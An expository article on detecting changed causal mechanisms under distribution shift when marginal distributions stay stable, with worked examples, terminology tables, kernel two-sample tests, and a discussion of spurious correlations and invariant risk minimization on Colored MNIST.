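# Detecting a changed mechanism under distribution shift when marginal distributions stay stable

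## Joint distributions, causal mechanisms and what a stable marginal means

Distribution shift is a difference between a predictive model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital might fit a model that estimates the risk of heart failure from age, blood pressure and medication. Two years later, the patients may be older, or a new treatment may have changed the risk associated with a given blood pressure. A plot of the patients' ages would reveal the first change, but the second may not appear in any plot of the inputs, because every input can keep its old distribution while the relation between inputs and outcome changes. The model's predictions then still look normal but are wrong more often.

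*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome between training and test data.

### Same totals, opposite relation

In an example with 100 commuters, $X$ is whether a person drives or takes the train, and $Y$ is whether that person arrives late. In spring the railway is under repair. By autumn the motorway is under repair instead.

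| Commuters | Spring: late | Spring: on time | Autumn: late | Autumn: on time | Row total, each season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Takes the train | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Column total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ is the set of four cell probabilities for a season. The marginal distributions $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ are the row and column totals, each of which describes one variable alone. The conditional distribution $P(Y\mid X)$ is each row divided by its total, so a driver's chance of arriving late was 10/50 = 0.2 in spring and 40/50 = 0.8 in autumn. Although the totals stayed the same, the correlation between driving and lateness went from −0.6 to +0.6.

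The joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables has four probabilities that sum to one, which leaves three free numbers. The totals fix two of them, and the third is the association between the variables. The number of late drivers could therefore be anything from 0 to 50 without changing any total. Adding variables quickly increases how many free numbers the marginals leave unfixed. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the joint distribution has 1,048,575 free numbers, and the marginals fix only 20 of them.

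### Three claims about stability

"The marginals are stable" can mean at least three different things, and people often run them together.

The weakest claim is that every per-feature marginal $P(X_j)$ is stable, where $X_j$ is a single input. A monitor that compares one histogram per input checks only this. Suppose the columns of the commuter table stood for a second input, such as whether the person carries a laptop. Both histograms would be identical in spring and autumn, but the correlation between the two inputs would have changed from negative to positive. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that drift can consist only of such a change in correlation, which a human observer has little hope of noticing unaided.

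A stronger claim is that the joint distribution of all inputs, $P(X)$, is stable. This implies that every per-feature marginal and every correlation among the inputs is stable, but it implies nothing about $Y$.

The outcome's marginal, $P(Y)$, can change even when $P(X)$ is stable, and checking it requires outcome data. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory where products a and b each make up half of output and each have a defect rate of 10%. The factory then halves product a's rate to 5%, which lowers the overall rate to 7.5% although the product mix, $P(X)$, is unchanged. If product b's rate had risen to 15% at the same time, the overall rate would have stayed at 10% even though both conditional probabilities had changed. A change in $P(Y)$ under a stable $P(X)$ therefore proves that $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, but $P(Y\mid X)$ can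 also change while $P(Y)$ stays the same.

A histogram of a model's predictions can detect some changes in $P(X)$, but it cannot detect changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. A fixed model computes its prediction $f(X)$ from the inputs alone, so the distribution of its predictions stays stable whenever $P(X)$ does. For example, a model fitted to the spring commuters would predict lateness for everyone on the train. It would label 50% of people late in both spring and autumn, while its accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The distribution of predictions can change if the per-feature marginals stay stable but the joint distribution $P(X)$ does not. In the laptop version of the table, a model that flags drivers with laptops would flag 10% of people in spring and 40% in autumn.

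Tasche (2023) notes that any two joint distributions with the same feature distribution are indistinguishable without labels. Estimating class frequencies in unlabelled data is therefore ill-posed without assumptions about how the data may have shifted.

Treating the season as one more variable also shows the difficulty. Hinder and colleagues use the fact that a process is free of drift exactly when data and time are statistically independent. A changed $P(Y\mid X)$ is then a dependence between outcome and time *given* the inputs. Among the commuters, mode of travel and lateness are each independent of season. When the two seasons are pooled, lateness is also independent of mode of travel, because all four combinations of the two are equally common. Each pair of variables is therefore independent, and the dependence appears only when all three are considered together.

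### From probabilities to mechanisms

The commuter table does not record *why* drivers were late. A structural causal model adds that information. As Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set it out, the model has a directed graph without cycles, in which arrows run from direct causes (a variable's "parents") to their effects, and one equation for each variable:

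$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, and $U_i$ is a noise term that collects everything the graph leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another, which amounts to assuming that no common cause is missing from the graph. That is a strong assumption. The function and its noise together give the conditional distribution $P(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$, the variable's mechanism, and the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

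$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example. Patient demographics $C$ influence both the dose $D$ of a drug and its effect $Y$, and the dose influences the effect. The joint distribution factors as $P(C)\,P(D\mid C)\,P(Y\mid D,C)$. If patients develop resistance to the drug, $P(Y\mid D,C)$ changes. $P(C)$ and $P(D\mid C)$ stay the same, so the joint distribution of the model's inputs, $C$ and $D$, does too.

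Other ways of factoring a joint distribution are valid but lack this property. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitude distribution $P(A)$ differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature given altitude, $P(T\mid A)$, should be nearly the same in both because it reflects physics. In the alternative factorization $P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$, both factors differ between the countries.

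An intervention is a change to one or more of the equations. A hard intervention, written $do(D=d)$ in Judea Pearl's notation, sets a variable to a constant and so cuts every arrow into it, as when an experimenter gives all patients the same dose. A soft intervention keeps the variable's parents but alters the function or the noise, and it need not be deliberate. Drug resistance is one example. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) treats each new environment as the result of soft interventions on an unknown subset of the mechanisms, with the graph held fixed. This excludes structural shift, in which an arrow appears or disappears. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a tax that begins to influence demand where previously only price did.

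$P(Y\mid X)$ is the outcome's mechanism when the model's inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. Otherwise, it generally mixes several mechanisms. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists three reasons it can change: the causal mechanism changed, the distribution of an unobserved common cause shifted, or the way patients entered the dataset distorted the relation between $X$ and $Y$. All three look the same statistically but need different remedies.

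### How many mechanisms change at once

Causal descriptions of shift rely on the principle of independent mechanisms. In the version by Schölkopf and colleagues, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. The variables themselves may still depend heavily on each other.

From this they draw the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that when the joint distribution changes a little, usually only a few of the mechanisms in the product have changed. The hypothesis is based on the independence principle rather than a count of real shifts, and the principle does not guarantee it. When two hospitals merge, the scanners, staff and patients may all change in the same week, even though each mechanism is as autonomous as before. The formal version in Perry and colleagues is also much weaker than "sparse" suggests, because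 it requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not.

A change in one mechanism can change several distributions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* notes that if the distribution of an unobserved common cause changes, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change even though every other mechanism stays the same.

When a mechanism changes, how surprising a stable marginal is depends on which marginal it is. If the outcome causes none of the inputs, a change in the outcome's mechanism leaves $P(X)$ stable, because that mechanism plays no part in generating the inputs. A stable $P(Y)$, however, is a coincidence. For a two-variable graph $X\to Y$, Perry and colleagues prove that a change in either mechanism must change $P(Y)$, provided the data satisfy faithfulness, the assumption that variables are never independent by numerical accident.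 The numbers in the commuter table were chosen to violate faithfulness. The total share arriving late stays at 50% only because exactly half the commuters drive. If 60% drove, the same change in mechanism would raise that share from 44% to 56%.

This is only a little comfort, because a near-coincidence is enough to hide the change. If 51% drove, the share arriving late would go from 49.4% to 50.6%, and few people would investigate so small a change.

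### One event, several names

Researchers use the terms for distribution shift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise them in 2012, but Webb and colleagues found the same problem three years later.

Researchers who study data streams generally use the term "concept drift", while those who compare a fixed training set with a fixed test set use "dataset shift". Webb and colleagues define a concept as $P(X,Y)$, so any change in the joint distribution counts as concept drift. Stream researchers divide concept drift into real drift, a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, and virtual drift, a change in $P(X)$. Barboza and colleagues, unlike Hinder and colleagues, also require virtual drift to leave $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged, which makes it the same as covariate shift.

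"Concept shift" has a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense, used here, is any change in $P(Y\mid X)$. For problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, Moreno-Torres and colleagues also require $P(X)$ to stay fixed, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Webb and colleagues call this narrower case "pure class drift". The narrow sense leaves no name for cases where both distributions change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed those cases but set them aside because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

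"Target shift" is the most confusing term. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), it means that $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats it as a synonym for label shift and prior probability shift. Barboza and colleagues use "target drift" for a change in the rule that generates the outcome from its causes, which is nearly the opposite. Webb and colleagues, however, give "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

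| Term | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | $P(X,Y)$, in any way | concept drift, distribution shift |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays | virtual drift (strict sense), population drift |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays | target shift, prior probability shift |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$, whatever the cause | real concept drift, class drift |
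| Target-mechanism shift | the rule that generates the outcome from its direct causes | target drift |
| Confounder shift | the distribution of a common cause of input and outcome | confounder drift |
| Structural shift | an arrow of the causal graph appears or disappears | structural drift |

The terms up to and including "concept shift" describe distributions, and the rest describe causes, so one event can have several names. Drug resistance, for example, is both a target-mechanism shift and a concept shift. Label shift usually produces concept shift too. Suppose a medical test detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. When half the people tested are ill, 80% of those who test positive are ill. When a fifth are ill, only 50% of those who test positive are ill, even though the test's error rates haven't changed. Each cause produces its own pattern of changed and unchanged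 distributions, called its footprint.

### Two-sample tests

To decide whether a distribution has changed, an analyst compares two finite samples, which can differ by chance alone. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution and rejects it if a measure of how far apart they are exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting when nothing has changed, and the analyst caps it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting when something has changed, and it depends on the size of the change, the number of observations and the choice of measure. With 51% of commuters driving, a standard comparison of the share arriving late would need about 27,000 people per season for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, while a comparison of lateness among drivers alone would need a few dozen.

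A widely used measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two observations are. With $a,a'$ drawn independently from one distribution and $b,b'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]$$

The value is large when observations resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble those from the other sample. For a finite table, with a kernel that equals 1 for identical entries and 0 otherwise, it is the sum of squared differences between cell probabilities. Between spring and autumn, this sum is $4\times 0.3^2=0.36$ for the joint table and 0 for either margin.

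The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. A polynomial kernel of degree two misses any difference between distributions with the same mean and variance. For a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A common way to set the threshold is a permutation test, which shuffles the pooled observations between the two samples many times and recomputes the MMD each time to see how often chance alone produces a value as large as the observed one. This holds the false-alarm rate at the chosen level, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes.

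Gretton and colleagues show that no test has a comparable guarantee of power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the kind of change. In their example, a second distribution puts equal weight on each of $m^2$ observations drawn from the first. A sample of $m$ from the second has a better than 60% chance of containing no repeats, and it is then equivalent to a sample from the first. So failing to reject does not show that the distributions are equal.

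A two-sample test on inputs alone can detect changes in $P(X)$ but not in $P(Y\mid X)$. A test on inputs and outcomes together can detect changes in $P(X,Y)$, but a rejection doesn't show whether $P(X)$ or $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, which is why separate conditional tests exist.

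## How a model that relies on a spurious correlation fails while the marginals stay the same

A model that relies on a spurious correlation can be accurate in training and wrong in use even when the distribution of each input stays the same. Two examples with binary variables, coded 1 and 0, show how this happens. In the second, the joint distribution of the inputs also stays the same.

### Example A: an input that depends on the outcome

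A model predicts a binary outcome $Y$ from two inputs, $S$ and $Z$. $Y$ takes each value with equal probability, and the inputs are independent given $Y$. $S$ equals $Y$ 75% of the time, both in training and after deployment. $Z$ equals $Y$ 90% of the time in training but 10% after deployment. For example, $Y$ could be whether a patient has a disease, $S$ a symptom, and $Z$ a code that staff enter when they suspect the disease. After deployment, new software reverses the code's meaning.

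In 80 typical cases, the counts are:

| $S$ | $Z$ | Training: $Y=1$ | Training: $Y=0$ | Deployment: $Y=1$ | Deployment: $Y=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 9 | 3 |

The most accurate rule for the training data picks the more common outcome in each row. That outcome is $Y=1$ in both rows where $Z=1$ and $Y=0$ in both rows where $Z=0$, so the rule predicts that $Y$ equals $Z$. It is right in 72 of 80 training cases (90%) and in 8 of 80 cases after deployment (10%). A model that uses $S$ alone is right in 60 of 80 cases (75%) in both periods.

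Each of $S$, $Z$ and $Y$ equals 1 in 40 of the 80 cases, before and after. So does the model's prediction, which is a copy of $Z$. The joint distribution of the inputs does change, because $S$ and $Z$ agree in 70% of training cases and in 30% of cases after deployment. (A model that outputs probabilities also becomes somewhat less confident on average.)

This change is easier to see when $S$ is more informative. The inputs agree when both match the outcome or neither does, which in training happens with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. If $S$ equalled $Y$ only 55% of the time, agreement would fall from 54% to 46%, while the model's accuracy would still fall from 90% to 10%. If $S$ were pure noise, agreement would be 50% in both periods.

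As in the commuter example, the marginal stays the same only because the two groups are equal in size. If 30% of patients had the disease, the share with $Z=1$ would rise from 34% to 66%. Equal class sizes are therefore the worst case for a monitor of per-feature marginals. They are common in machine learning experiments because researchers often balance their datasets.

Only the mechanism $P(Z\mid Y)$ changed. The disease is as common as before and produces the symptom as often. But $P(Y\mid S,Z)$ changed in every row of the table, so this is a concept shift without a target-mechanism shift. For example, among patients with both the symptom and the code, the share with the disease fell from 96% to 25%.

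### Example B: a hidden common cause

In example B, $C$ is a fair coin that the model cannot observe. The outcome $Y$ equals $C$ 90% of the time throughout. The only input, $Z$, equals $C$ 95% of the time in training and 5% of the time after deployment. Given $C$, $Z$ and $Y$ are independent, so the probability that they agree is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$$

in training and

$$0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95=0.14$$

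after deployment. A model that predicts $Z$ therefore falls from 86% accuracy to 14%.

$P(Z)$, $P(Y)$, $P(C)$ and $P(Y\mid C)$ are all unchanged. Since $Z$ is the only input, no test on the inputs can detect the change. Someone who could see $C$ would predict $Y$ with 90% accuracy in both periods.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) give a similar medical example in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. A model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, which also differ in style, such as their text, orientation and colouring. Each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols, so style helps predict the department and, through it, the diagnosis. If nobody records the department, the model learns to use style as a predictor, which becomes unreliable when a department buys a new machine.

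### Why training favours the fragile input

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training data. In example A, using $Z$ as the prediction gives 10% errors and using $S$ gives 25%, so training selects $Z$. A single training set doesn't show which relation will last. More data from the same source only makes the estimate of $Z$'s 90% accuracy more precise, and a held-out test set from that source confirms it.

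A model that outputs probabilities uses both inputs, but in unequal amounts. With $s$ and $z$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 1 or 0, Bayes' rule gives for the training data

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,z)}{P(Y=0\mid s,z)}=s\log 3+z\log 9.$$

The weight on each input is the log of the odds that the input is right, which are 3 to 1 for $S$ and 9 to 1 for $Z$. Since $\log 9$ is twice $\log 3$, the model's prediction follows $Z$ whenever the two disagree. After deployment, the correct weight on $Z$ is $-\log 9$, and the correct weight on $S$ is the same as before. The fitted weights were correct for the training distribution, but that distribution no longer holds.

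A model depends more on a spuriously correlated input when the stable input is less predictive. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers to predict which of two professions a short biography described. They selected the training data so that gender nearly determined the profession, and reversed that association in the test data. Ordinary training reached 28.3% test accuracy for the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies. It reached 58.4% for the five least similar pairs, presumably because the text itself was more informative.

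Inputs that the outcome causes are especially tempting. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three numerical variables:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1)$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of the outcome, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

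$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

With $\sigma^2=10$, the model gives the cause, $X_1$, a weight of 0.09 and the effect, $X_2$, a weight of 0.91. $X_1$ contains no information about the noise in $Y$, whereas $X_2$ includes that noise because it is a measurement of $Y$. Adding $X_2$ to the model cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91, so an optimiser that minimises training error will use it.

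The improvement depends on a second mechanism, which turns $Y$ into $X_2$. This mechanism can change when a laboratory replaces a test or a hospital changes how it records a diagnosis, even if the outcome arises as before. If the arrow from $Y$ to $Z$ in example A disappeared, accuracy would fall to 50%. The prediction $\hat Y=X_1$ doesn't depend on the second mechanism.

Some effects of the outcome are still good inputs. The symptom $S$ in example A is also an effect of the disease, but it stays reliable. Using a fragile input is not always a mistake either. Subbaswamy and colleagues find that stable models limit the worst case, while unstable ones can do better on average. In example A, a developer who avoids $Z$ loses 15 percentage points of accuracy for as long as nothing changes. Using $Z$ gives higher expected accuracy if the probability of a reversal is below about 19%. That risk might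 be reasonable for a film recommender, but it would be harder to defend for a diagnosis.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the image version of example A in 2019 from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time. They divided the images into three environments, each representing a set of data from one source or one set of conditions, and coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in a second and 10% in the test environment.

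They trained small neural networks and averaged the accuracies over ten runs:

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization, coloured images | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A network that used colour alone would have scored 85% in training and 10% in the test. The 87.4% training accuracy is higher than any rule could achieve on fresh images from the two training environments, so the networks had probably also memorised some training images. They still relied mainly on colour. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) repeated the experiment with slightly different percentages and found that the internal features of the ordinarily trained network formed two clusters, one for red images and one for green.

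In all three environments, about half the images are red and the mix of digits is the same. But colour agrees with the digit's original group in 65% and 70% of images in the two training environments and in only 30% of test images. The joint distribution of colour and shape therefore shifts even though neither shifts separately, while Majumdar treats the dataset as free of covariate shift. Cross-tabulating colour against digit would reveal the change without any labels.

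### Whether invariance training removes the problem

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, or IRM, as a remedy. It looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Colour fails this requirement, because the best prediction from colour is 80% certain in one environment and 90% certain in the other. Shape meets it, at 75% in both. Since searching for such a representation directly is hard, the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

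$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

$R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model's output, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty is large if multiplying the output by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in some environment. A model based on colour would have lower error if its predictions were more confident in one environment and less confident in the other, so it is penalised in both. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

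On Colored MNIST this recovered most of the lost accuracy, but later results were less consistent. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports running the original IRM code on another coloured version of MNIST, with two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the penalty can also do harm. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs. The stable input was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% after it reversed. After the reversal, the squared loss was 0.28 for ordinary training, 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM and 0.38 for the practical form. All three models still classified by the stable input, so their accuracy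 was the same, but the practical form's confidence was the most misplaced. The calculation used the exact distributions, so the failure came from the penalty rather than from small samples.

A more basic limitation is that IRM can discard a shortcut only if its strength varies within the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that if the shortcut is related to the outcome in the same way in every environment, no amount of data identifies the stable inputs. If the relationship does vary, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed. They also construct problems where an exhaustive search would find the stable inputs but, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm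 could.

Zhou and colleagues also tested IRM on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst. When the shortcut was strong in all environments, IRM raised this accuracy from 68% to 74%. Removing the shared bias from the data helped far more, bringing ordinary training alone to 84% and IRM to 86%.

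The most favourable results for IRM come from Grunenwald and colleagues, who inserted artificial shortcut words into reviews, news articles and film descriptions. Some shortcuts depended on the label, as in example A, some depended on a hidden fair coin, as in example B, and others came from selective sampling. In all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, IRM beat ordinary training after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. With a label-dependent word in book reviews, for example, IRM's accuracy after the reversal was 67.2%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary training.

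These conditions favored IRM because the researchers had built environments in which the shortcut varied, and they trained only the last layer of the network. When they used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews, a light penalty raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as heavy made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%, perhaps because a name carries some real information about a film. Earlier work they review also found little or no consistent benefit with naturally occurring environments, such as genres of text.

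Majumdar's method uses the order in which the data arrived instead of environment labels. It performs about as well as IRM on Colored MNIST but, like IRM, it works only if the shortcut varies during training. Invariance training therefore removes some shortcuts that already vary in the training data, though with trade-offs. It doesn't protect against a shortcut that first changes after deployment.

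Another remedy is to match the distribution of features between training and deployment, but this can make the model worse. In example A, a method that looks for features with the same distribution in both periods could discard $S$ and keep $Z$, because the distribution of $Z$ alone does not change and $Z$ gives the lowest training error. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports this kind of failure on datasets with spurious correlations, where several matching methods tended to align backgrounds, gender or colour instead of the relevant features. Most of the established methods in its comparison generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training.

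### Shortcuts and monitoring in hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send those patients straight to intensive care, but the records the model used did not include that step. The original study was meant to help with triage, the decision whether to admit a patient at all, which is made before any intensive care. The model would therefore have classed asthma patients as low-risk when they were not. Strictly speaking, the association was unstable rather than spurious, since asthma did lead to the care that kept patients alive.

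The danger in that case comes from a change in $P(\text{intensive care}\mid\text{asthma})$. The share of patients with asthma could be the same in the records and in triage, so comparing the shares would not reveal the danger. If the records had included intensive care, a model could have accounted for it, and its predictions would not have depended on the admission policy.

There is less evidence from models in live use. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* reports that most studies of how clinical models perform over time have used registries or research datasets. It instead examines two models running in the records system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. One, LACE+, predicts hospital readmission, and the other predicts suicidal behaviour. The researchers compared the predictions the models had made in real time with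 the outcomes, month by month. They aimed to measure changes in performance, not to trace a particular shortcut.

The LACE+ check used the ratio of observed to expected readmissions, where the expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. This ratio compares the average outcome with the average prediction, not the distributions of individual inputs. It also covers only readmissions to the same medical centre, so a change in where patients go could look like a change in the model's performance.

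The ratio would not reveal the failure in example A either. A model with the training probabilities predicts 40 cases of disease among the 80 patients in each period, and 40 occur in each, so the ratio is 1 before and after the reversal, while accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. To find the failure, an analyst has to compare predictions with outcomes patient by patient, or at least within groups of patients who have similar predicted risks.

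## What each type of shift changes in the marginal and conditional distributions

A shift's footprint follows from the causal graph. If the data include every variable in the graph, the input distribution is the product of all the mechanisms, summed over the values of the outcome:

$$P(X)=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)\prod_j P(X_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j)$$

Dividing the joint distribution by $P(X)$ gives $P(Y\mid X)$. Every mechanism that doesn't involve $Y$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

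$$P(Y\mid X)\;\propto\; P(Y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)\prod_{k:\,Y\to X_k}P(X_k\mid \mathrm{PA}_k)$$

The sign $\propto$ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With complete data, $P(Y\mid X)$ can therefore change only if the mechanism of the outcome or of one of its direct effects changes. Changes to other mechanisms can still alter $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$.

Data are rarely complete, and a change elsewhere in the graph can alter $P(Y\mid X)$ through a hidden variable. To track such changes, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* adds a shift variable $S$ to the graph. $S$ labels the environment, such as 0 for training and 1 for deployment, and has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between the two. A conditional distribution $P(A\mid B)$ is the same in both environments if $B$ blocks every path from $S$ to $A$.

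Under the rule called d-separation, $B$ blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where the arrows do not meet head to head. $B$ also blocks a path if two arrows on it meet head to head at a variable and $B$ contains neither that variable nor any of its effects. The head-to-head case differs because two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. For example, if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

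Barboza and colleagues classify shifts by where in the causal graph the change occurs. In exogenous drift, the distribution of a variable with no causes in the graph changes. In endogenous drift, the rule that produces a variable from its causes changes, and this is called target drift if the variable is the outcome. The other two categories are confounder drift and structural drift. Any of these can affect an observed or a hidden variable, and which marginal and conditional distributions change often depends on whether the variable is observed.

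### Covariate shift and label shift

A change among the inputs produces covariate shift if the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. Suppose that 40 of 100 commuters drive, 40 take the train and 20 cycle, and that they arrive late 20%, 80% and 50% of the time, respectively. Then 10 drivers and 10 train passengers switch to bicycles. This changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$. The overall share arriving late would usually change as well, but here it stays at 50% because equal numbers left the groups with rates 30 points below and above the cyclists' 50%.

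The accuracy of the best possible rule still falls, from 74% to 68%, because there are now more cyclists, each late with probability 50%. So a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. Covariate shift can also expose a model to cases absent from its training data. The essay *Dataset Shifts* gives the example of a vehicle tested in a wind tunnel that cannot produce some of the winds found on the road.

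In a covariate shift, the arrow from $S$ may lead to an input with no causes, to an input that depends on other inputs, or to a hidden variable that affects the outcome only through the inputs. In each case, the inputs block the path from $S$ to $Y$.

Label shift belongs to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Since $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives for two classes, with $P'$ for distributions after the shift,

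$$\frac{P'(Y{=}1\mid x)}{P'(Y{=}0\mid x)}=\frac{P(Y{=}1\mid x)}{P(Y{=}0\mid x)}\times\frac{P'(Y{=}1)/P'(Y{=}0)}{P(Y{=}1)/P(Y{=}0)}$$

The odds change by the same factor for every $x$. In the medical test described earlier, the share of ill people fell from a half to a fifth, which multiplied the odds by one quarter, so the odds of illness after a positive test fell from 4:1 to 1:1. The odds stay the same only for an input that identifies the class with certainty, because they are already zero or infinite.

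With two classes, label shift also has to show up in the inputs, because

$$P'(X)-P(X)=\big[P'(Y{=}1)-P(Y{=}1)\big]\,\big[P(X\mid Y{=}1)-P(X\mid Y{=}0)\big]$$

Under label shift with two classes, $P(X)$ stays fixed only if prevalence hasn't changed or the inputs carry no information about the class. In the medical test, the share of positive results falls from 50% to 32%. A single input's marginal can stay fixed if that input is informative only in combination with others. With three or more classes, the whole of $P(X)$ can stay fixed, because a fall in the prevalence of two classes can offset a rise in a third.

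*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* also considers the opposite case, "conditional shift", in which $P(Y)$ stays fixed and $P(X\mid Y)$ changes. For example, if a health service screens more people for lung cancer, it finds cancers earlier, when fewer patients have lost much weight. This changes the distribution of weight loss among cancer patients. When $P(Y)$ also changes, the paper calls this generalized target shift.

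It proposes reweighting or transforming the training data until their input distribution matches that of the test data. For conditional shift, this requires constraints on how $P(X\mid Y)$ can change, because the input distribution may not reveal the shift. In example A, if the reversed diagnostic code is the only input, its distribution is the same before and after the reversal, so the training inputs already match the test inputs and the method makes no correction.

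*Dataset Shifts* points out that researchers often call any change in $P(X)$ a covariate shift. This hides the difference between covariate and conditional shifts. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, volunteers wrote the digits specified on a form, so the label caused the image. Rotating or blurring the images is therefore a conditional shift, although many papers would describe it as a covariate shift.

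### Combinations of covariate and label shift

Both shifts can happen together, for instance when a dataset over-represents some kinds of patient and also over-represents the ill. *Factorizable joint shift* covers this case. It means that the new joint distribution equals the old one multiplied by a function of $x$ and a function of $y$:

$$P'(x,y)=P(x,y)\,h(x)\,g(y)$$

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that any factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round. It also notes that unlabelled inputs alone don't determine which such shift has occurred.

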